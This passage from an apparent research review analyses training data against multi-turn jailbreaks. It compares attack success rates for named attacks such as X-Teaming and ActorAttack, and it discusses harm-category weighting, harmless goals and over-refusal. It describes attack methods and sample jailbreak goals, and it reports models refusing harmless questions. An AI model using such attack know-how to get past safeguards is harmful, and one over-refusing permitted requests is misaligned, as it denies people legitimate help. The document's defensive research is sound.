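| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu and SafeMTData | 93.7% | 8.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu and XGuard-Train | 52.2% | 18.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu and SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu and XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 29.6% |

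The 28.3% doesn't come from this table. In their text, Rahman and colleagues give X-Teaming rates of 49.1% for Llama with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train, which makes the averages over both attacks 29.0% and 20.8%. The relative difference is

(29.0 − 20.8) / 29.0 ≈ 28.3%.

The 93.7% and 52.2% rates in the table come from a stronger version of X-Teaming, with up to fifty plans per goal and ten messages per conversation. The lower rates in the text probably come from the ordinary version, which the researchers seem to have used for the Tulu-only model as well. If so, the Tulu-only row isn't directly comparable with the two below it, and the apparent rise from 80.5% to 93.7% doesn't mean that SafeMTData made Llama less safe.

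XGuard-Train's relative advantage is nearly the same whether one uses the figures in the text or the table. In the table, its average is 31% below that of SafeMTData for both Llama and Qwen. But the absolute levels are very different. Going by the text alone, about one X-Teaming attack in five still works on the XGuard-Train model, while the table shows that a persistent attacker succeeds on more than half of the goals.

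Each data set protects better than the other against the attack that produced its own dialogues, SafeMTData against ActorAttack and XGuard-Train against X-Teaming. An average over these two attacks mostly measures the size of those advantages, and it would change if other attacks were included. Each set's performance against the other's attack is more informative. For Qwen, XGuard-Train reduced ActorAttack's success rate by 15% relative to Tulu alone, while SafeMTData reduced X-Teaming's by only 2%. For Llama, the reductions were 57% and 39% respectively, the latter calculated with the figures from the text. XGuard-Train therefore seems to protect somewhat better against an unfamiliar attack.

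This could be due to its wider range of goals, but several other things changed at the same time:

| | SafeMTData | XGuard-Train subset |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1,680 | about 14,000 |
| Distinct goals | at most 600 | several thousand |
| Attack that wrote the dialogues | ActorAttack | X-Teaming, with more varied plans |
| Source of the goals | circuit-breaker list | WildJailbreak |

Both models trained for three passes over their data, so the one trained on XGuard-Train probably also took about eight times as many training steps on safety examples. The refusals in the two datasets were written by different models, and the choice of model made a difference in the Mistral experiment. Qwen's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 70% to 33% after training on SafeMTData and to 63% after training on XGuard-Train, so the two runs affected more than the model's response to attacks.

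In single-message tests, the models showed no sign of a stronger general habit of refusing. On plain harmful requests from the WildGuard test set, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 6.7% with Tulu alone, 7.3% with SafeMTData and 7.5% with XGuard-Train. Qwen's rates were 10.0%, 11.2% and 13.1%, respectively. On disguised requests, XGuard-Train lowered Llama's rate from 25.8% to 23.7% but raised Qwen's from 27.3% to 28.8%. Most of these differences are small, and the rates on plain requests were already too low to improve much. But with Tulu alone, both models answered over a quarter of the disguised requests harmfully, and adding thousands of refusals on a wide range of harms barely helped. What the models learned from the multi-turn dialogues seems to apply mainly to multi-turn conversations.

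### An experiment that would separate goals from tactics

To find out what the goals contribute, a team would have to change them while keeping everything else the same. It could start with a pool of goals in six categories, remove the near-duplicates, and build five training sets:

| Set | Categories | Attacks that write the dialogues | Goals | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all six | ActorAttack | 1,200 | 1,200 |
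| B | four of the six | ActorAttack | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| C | all six | ActorAttack and X-Teaming | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| D | four of the six | ActorAttack and X-Teaming | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| E | all six | ActorAttack | the same as in A | 4,800 |

One model would write all the refusals from a single template, and every run would use the same settings. The team would then attack each trained model with new goals from all six categories, using ActorAttack, X-Teaming and Crescendo. None of the sets contains Crescendo attacks, so these would test how the models handle an attack they weren't trained on.

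Comparing A with B on the two missing categories measures how well refusals transfer across categories under a multi-turn attack. If the model trained on B does as well as the one trained on A, it learned a general habit of refusing, but if it does no better than the untrained model, it learned to refuse only on the topics it was trained on. Comparing A with C under Crescendo shows whether varied tactics help with an unfamiliar attack when the number of goals stays the same. Set E shows how much of the improvement comes just from having more dialogues, and D shows whether varied tactics also make refusals spread further across categories.

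Each pair of missing categories needs its own version of B and D, because the result could depend heavily on which harms the team leaves out. With three pairs, that makes nine training runs, or 27 if the team does each one three times to allow for chance. Lu and colleagues needed 40 minutes to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, so 27 runs would take roughly a day on one GPU, allowing extra time for the larger set. Running and judging the attacks would take considerably more resources.

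The test also needs harmless questions from all six categories, to show whether a model recognises harm in the categories left out of training or just refuses anything that sounds risky. The omitted categories should include an obvious harm, such as weapons, and one that resembles normal help, such as medical advice. If transfer depends on whether the model already recognises the harm, set B should protect much better against attacks about weapons than against attacks that seek dangerous medical advice.

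## How should goals be divided among harm categories?

Training on some harms only partly protects against others, so a team building a training set has to decide how many examples to give each harm category. It could keep the proportions of the list its goals come from, take the same number from every category, or choose something in between. It could also give extra examples to the most damaging harms, or to those where the current model fails most often. None of the papers discussed here trains the same model under two of these rules, so the evidence for each is indirect.

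### Source proportions or equal numbers

Rahman and colleagues seem to have kept WildJailbreak's category proportions when they sampled 10,000 goals for XGuard-Train. MTSA draws goals at random from its pool, which preserves the pool's proportions on average. Keeping the source's proportions gives every goal about the same number of dialogues, and researchers don't have to justify a set of category weights.

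The objection to keeping the source's proportions is that they only reflect how many goals people happened to write in each category. MultiBreak's pool has more than five times as many goals on fraud as on self-harm and manipulative AI. Attacks also succeed more often in some categories than in others, so a team that wants to keep the proportions has to recheck them in the finished dialogues.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, instead gave each of 11 harm categories the same number of seed goals, 24. Their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests single-message attacks. They tried about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models. In each category, they kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models and ranked them by how many models answered safely. Two people then chose 24 of the top 75, favouring short, clear requests.

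Equal numbers of goals per category make sense in a test because they make each category's result about equally precise. With 24 goals and a failure rate of 20%, the margin of error for one model is about 16 percentage points either way. A category with only 3.7% of the benchmark's 264 goals would have ten, and the margin would be about 25 points.

A training set doesn't need equal precision, but equal numbers keep a small category from getting so few examples that the model barely learns to refuse that harm. How often goals must be reused to get equal numbers depends on the size of the pool. WildJailbreak has about 50,000 goals in 13 categories, so Rahman and colleagues could have taken 769 from each without using any goal twice, if each category had at least 1.5% of the list. A team with a few thousand goals would have to reuse those in the small categories many times.

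### A rule in between

One formula covers both rules and everything between them:

share of category i = nᵢᵃ / Σ nⱼᵃ,

where nᵢ is the number of goals available in category i and a is a number from 0 to 1. At a = 1, the categories keep their original proportions, and at a = 0 they all get the same share. Developers of multilingual models use the same formula to give languages with little text a larger part in training.

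The table applies it to 10,000 training examples, using the shares that Song and colleagues report for MultiBreak's nine broad categories. The goal counts assume that these shares describe their pool of 3,010 goals.

| Category | Goals in pool | Examples at a = 1 | Examples at a = 0.5 | Examples at a = 0 | Examples per goal at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and manipulative AI risks | 111 | 370 | 661 | 1,111 | 10.0 |
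| Sexual and adult content | 138 | 460 | 738 | 1,111 | 8.0 |
| High-risk regulated advice | 247 | 820 | 985 | 1,111 | 4.5 |
| Weapons and hazardous substances | 265 | 880 | 1,020 | 1,111 | 4.2 |
| Cyber intrusion and malware | 301 | 1,000 | 1,087 | 1,111 | 3.7 |
| Violence and exploitation | 376 | 1,250 | 1,216 | 1,111 | 3.0 |
| Privacy, property and public order | 436 | 1,450 | 1,309 | 1,111 | 2.5 |
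| Harmful speech and information integrity | 527 | 1,750 | 1,438 | 1,111 | 2.1 |
| Fraud and market deception | 608 | 2,020 | 1,545 | 1,111 | 1.8 |

At a = 1, every goal gets about 3.3 examples. Giving each harm category an equal share triples the number of self-harm examples, but the team has to use each of the 111 self-harm goals ten times. At a = 0.5, self-harm gets 661 examples, or about six per goal, and fraud gets about two and a half per goal.

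The formula doesn't require a to be 0.5. One practical way to choose a is to limit how often a goal may be reused. If the team wants at most about five examples for any goal, a has to be at least about 0.65 with this pool.

Setting a = 0.5 also limits the effect of near-duplicates that the team has missed. If half the entries in a category are copies, they double the category's weight in the formula at a = 1 but multiply it by only about 1.4 at a = 0.5. Equal shares would stop duplicates from affecting the category's share, but repeated goals would still take up space within the category.

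The small categories are small because few people wrote goals for them, so writing more goals may be better than any value of a. To give self-harm and manipulative AI 1,111 examples at the usual 3.3 per goal, the team would need about 335 goals, or 224 more than the pool contains. A language model can draft the extra goals in minutes, and one person can read them in a day.

### Weighting by severity or by failure

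Equal shares treat a misleading advertisement and a chemical weapon as equally important. A team that disagrees can multiply each category's term in the formula by a weight wᵢ:

share of category i = wᵢnᵢᵃ / Σ wⱼnⱼᵃ.

With a = 0.5, tripling the weight for weapons raises that category from 1,020 to 2,542 of the 10,000 examples. Fraud falls from 1,545 to 1,284, and nearly ten dialogues have to come from each weapons goal.

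Maple and colleagues used a set of criteria to decide which test results to publish, and the same criteria could help a team set the weights. They considered how severe and widespread the worst realistic harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered how capable the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials. This last question matters most for training, because a refusal protects people only if the attacker needed the information.

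The main objection is that severity doesn't determine how many examples a model needs. A model might learn to refuse requests about nerve agents from 50 examples and still give bad advice about medicines after 500. It may be better to use severity to set the standard a model has to meet, for example by adding weapons dialogues until almost no attack in that category succeeds.

This is close to the last rule, which is to add examples where the current model fails. That rule avoids using examples on harms the model already refuses, but it depends heavily on how the team measures failure. Maple and colleagues sent the same goals to eight open models, first as plain requests and then with eleven kinds of attack. The table shows the models' failure rates for six of the 11 categories, and how many of 10,000 examples each category would get if the team divided them in proportion to the failure rates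 of all 11.

| Category | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, attacked | Examples by plain failures | Examples by attacked failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 128 | 813 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 299 | 870 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 427 | 721 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 1,154 | 1,105 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 1,453 | 1,062 |
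| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | 1,667 | 861 |

A team that tested only plain requests would give sexual content thirteen times as many examples as violent crimes. If it tested with attacks, it would give the two nearly the same number and divide the examples fairly evenly across all categories. For a multi-turn training set, the team should measure failures under multi-turn attacks.

These figures are rough. The rate for plain requests about violent crimes comes from three unsafe answers out of 192, and all the rates depend on which goals were selected. The automatic judge also makes errors. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged safe answers less often in the benchmark, because it flagged only 18.7% of all the answers to attacks there, but it isn't clear how much less often, or whether its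 errors were equally common in every category.

Pipelines that keep only successful attacks unintentionally apply a version of the failure rule. But the failures are the target model's, and the target is often not the model being trained.

Failure rates can also mislead when people disagree about what counts as a failure. A team applying the failure rule would add examples in regulated advice, adult content and harmful speech, where Song and colleagues found two defences weakest. Some of the "failures" are probably answers many developers would accept, and the added examples would teach the model to refuse them.

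### Harmless goals on the same topics

All of these rules divide up refusals, but what a model learns about a topic also depends on the harmless conversations in its training. Suppose a set has 985 refusals on medical, legal and financial advice, plus 10,000 ordinary chats, of which 100 are about those subjects. About 91% of the training conversations on these subjects end in a refusal, so a model can do well on the data by refusing whenever someone mentions a medicine or a contract. If the team adds 985 harmless conversations about the same subjects, the share of refusals falls to 48%, and the model has to base its refusals on what the user wants.

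The plan should therefore also divide harmless goals among the categories, with more in the categories that have more harmful goals. JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful goals with harmless ones, is a useful model.

For MTSA, Guo and colleagues took 3,000 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a general collection of conversations, without matching them by topic to the harmful goals. The mixture seems to have preserved the models' general usefulness, since Zephyr's score on the MT-Bench conversation test was 6.76 before training and 6.78 after.

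Its effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's table and text conflict. Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look risky and 200 unsafe ones. Their results table shows scores falling from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama 2, where lower is better. In the text, however, they report that over-refusal rose by 5.62%. The score in the table may also count unsafe prompts that the model answered, in which case it could improve even if the model refused more safe prompts.

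X-Boundary uses the risky-sounding harmless prompts from OR-Bench's pool, with helpful answers by GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues also added a term to the training objective,

L = average of max(0, cos(r, b)),

where r is the trained model's internal representation of a refusal to a harmful request, and b is the original model's representation of a risky-looking but harmless question with its answer. The term is zero once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart, so training pushes refusals away from harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

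They added the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B. The table averages their results over three multi-turn attacks and four over-refusal tests.

| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Single-message harmful data | 34.8% | 12.4% |
| + multi-turn harmful data | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| + harmless prompts | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| + separation term | 13.7% | 11.9% |

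The multi-turn data cut the attack success rate that remained after single-message training by about two thirds, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless questions. The harmless prompts and the separation term together reversed the rise in refusals, while the attack success rate went up by less than three points. The prompts alone reversed about 60% of the rise, but much of that improvement came on the test from the same source as the prompts. Lu and colleagues warn that simply adding more harmless prompts makes attacks succeed much more often, so a team adding them has to measure both attack success and refusals of harmless questions.

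Neither mixture teaches the model to tell harmful and harmless conversations apart when both look like attacks. In multi-turn training data, a long role-play conversation that gradually gets more specific nearly always ends in a refusal. A model could learn to refuse that pattern, and would then also refuse a novelist or a nurse who asks several follow-up questions. Maple and colleagues mention this risk for single-message attacks. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because these models react to the signs of a jailbreak, whatever the request. To prevent this, a team could have the same attacker program write conversations towards the harmless goals and pair them with helpful answers.

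It should also measure over-refusal separately for each harm category. The main results tables in the MTSA, X-Boundary and XGuard-Train papers give one rate per test, so a large problem in one area could go unnoticed. If MTSA's rise of 5.62% means percentage points, it comes to about 14 more refusals among XSTest's 250 safe prompts. These would hardly matter if they were spread over many subjects, but if they all concerned medicines, the model might have become useless for a whole class of questions. Breaking down the XSTest results wouldn't easily settle this, because XSTest groups prompts by why they look risky, such as a word with a violent second meaning, and not by type of harm.

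### Harms on which policies differ

The usual pipeline pairs each goal on the seed list with a refusal. Hardly any developer would object to this for malware or child sexual exploitation. But developers have different policies on adult content, political persuasion, and legal or medical advice, so whoever compiles the list chooses one of those policies, perhaps without noticing.

The MLCommons standard has a "Specialized Advice" category for financial, legal, medical and electoral questions. A model may answer these in full if it includes a disclaimer that it isn't a professional and can make mistakes. Maple and colleagues left the category out of their benchmark because a person who jailbreaks a model will ignore a disclaimer anyway. Pairing MultiBreak's advice dialogues with standard refusals would train a model to withhold answers that the MLCommons standard allows.

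Leaving the category out of a training set would also be a mistake, since wrong advice about a medicine can injure someone. The team could keep the goals and change the replies. When a user asks for a dangerous dose, the model should refuse and explain the danger. It should answer a question about what a contract clause usually means, and suggest a lawyer for anything important. The balance between these two kinds of reply then matters more than the number of examples in the category.

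Some goals on adult content combine harmful and lawful elements. Song and colleagues print one about a covert online service for voyeurism and explicit material. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite declined to plan it but offered guidance on running a legal adult business based on consent. That reply would suit developers who allow adult businesses, but others would prefer a plain refusal. Replies to such goals need to identify the harmful part, here the covert filming, or the model may learn to refuse the whole subject.

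Political persuasion is harder to divide this way. Another of MultiBreak's goals is to write campaign messages for a named candidate in a Brazilian election. Qwen3-8B refused to promote a specific candidate, then wrote much the same material for an unnamed one. A judge could reasonably count the attack as a success or a failure. One developer might allow campaign writing and forbid only false claims and fake identities, while another might forbid all campaign work. The goal's wording doesn't show which policy the training set is meant to teach.

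How much these choices matter depends on the rule for dividing goals. In the worked example, adult content and regulated advice together get 1,280 of the 10,000 examples under source proportions and 2,222 under equal shares. A team that uses equal shares to protect small categories would therefore also give much more weight to two subjects developers disagree about.

The MLCommons standard offers a way to keep such disagreements out of the labels. Annotators give each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. A separate document lists which ratings count as a violation in each category. For most categories, a 2 on either scale is enough, but for sexual content only the rating for practical help counts. MLCommons can therefore change its policy by rewriting that document, without having people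 relabel the answers.

A training set could do the same by storing the category and goal with each dialogue and offering two replies for disputed goals, one that refuses and one that helps within limits. Each developer could then pick the replies that match its policy, or drop a category and rerun the formula on the rest.
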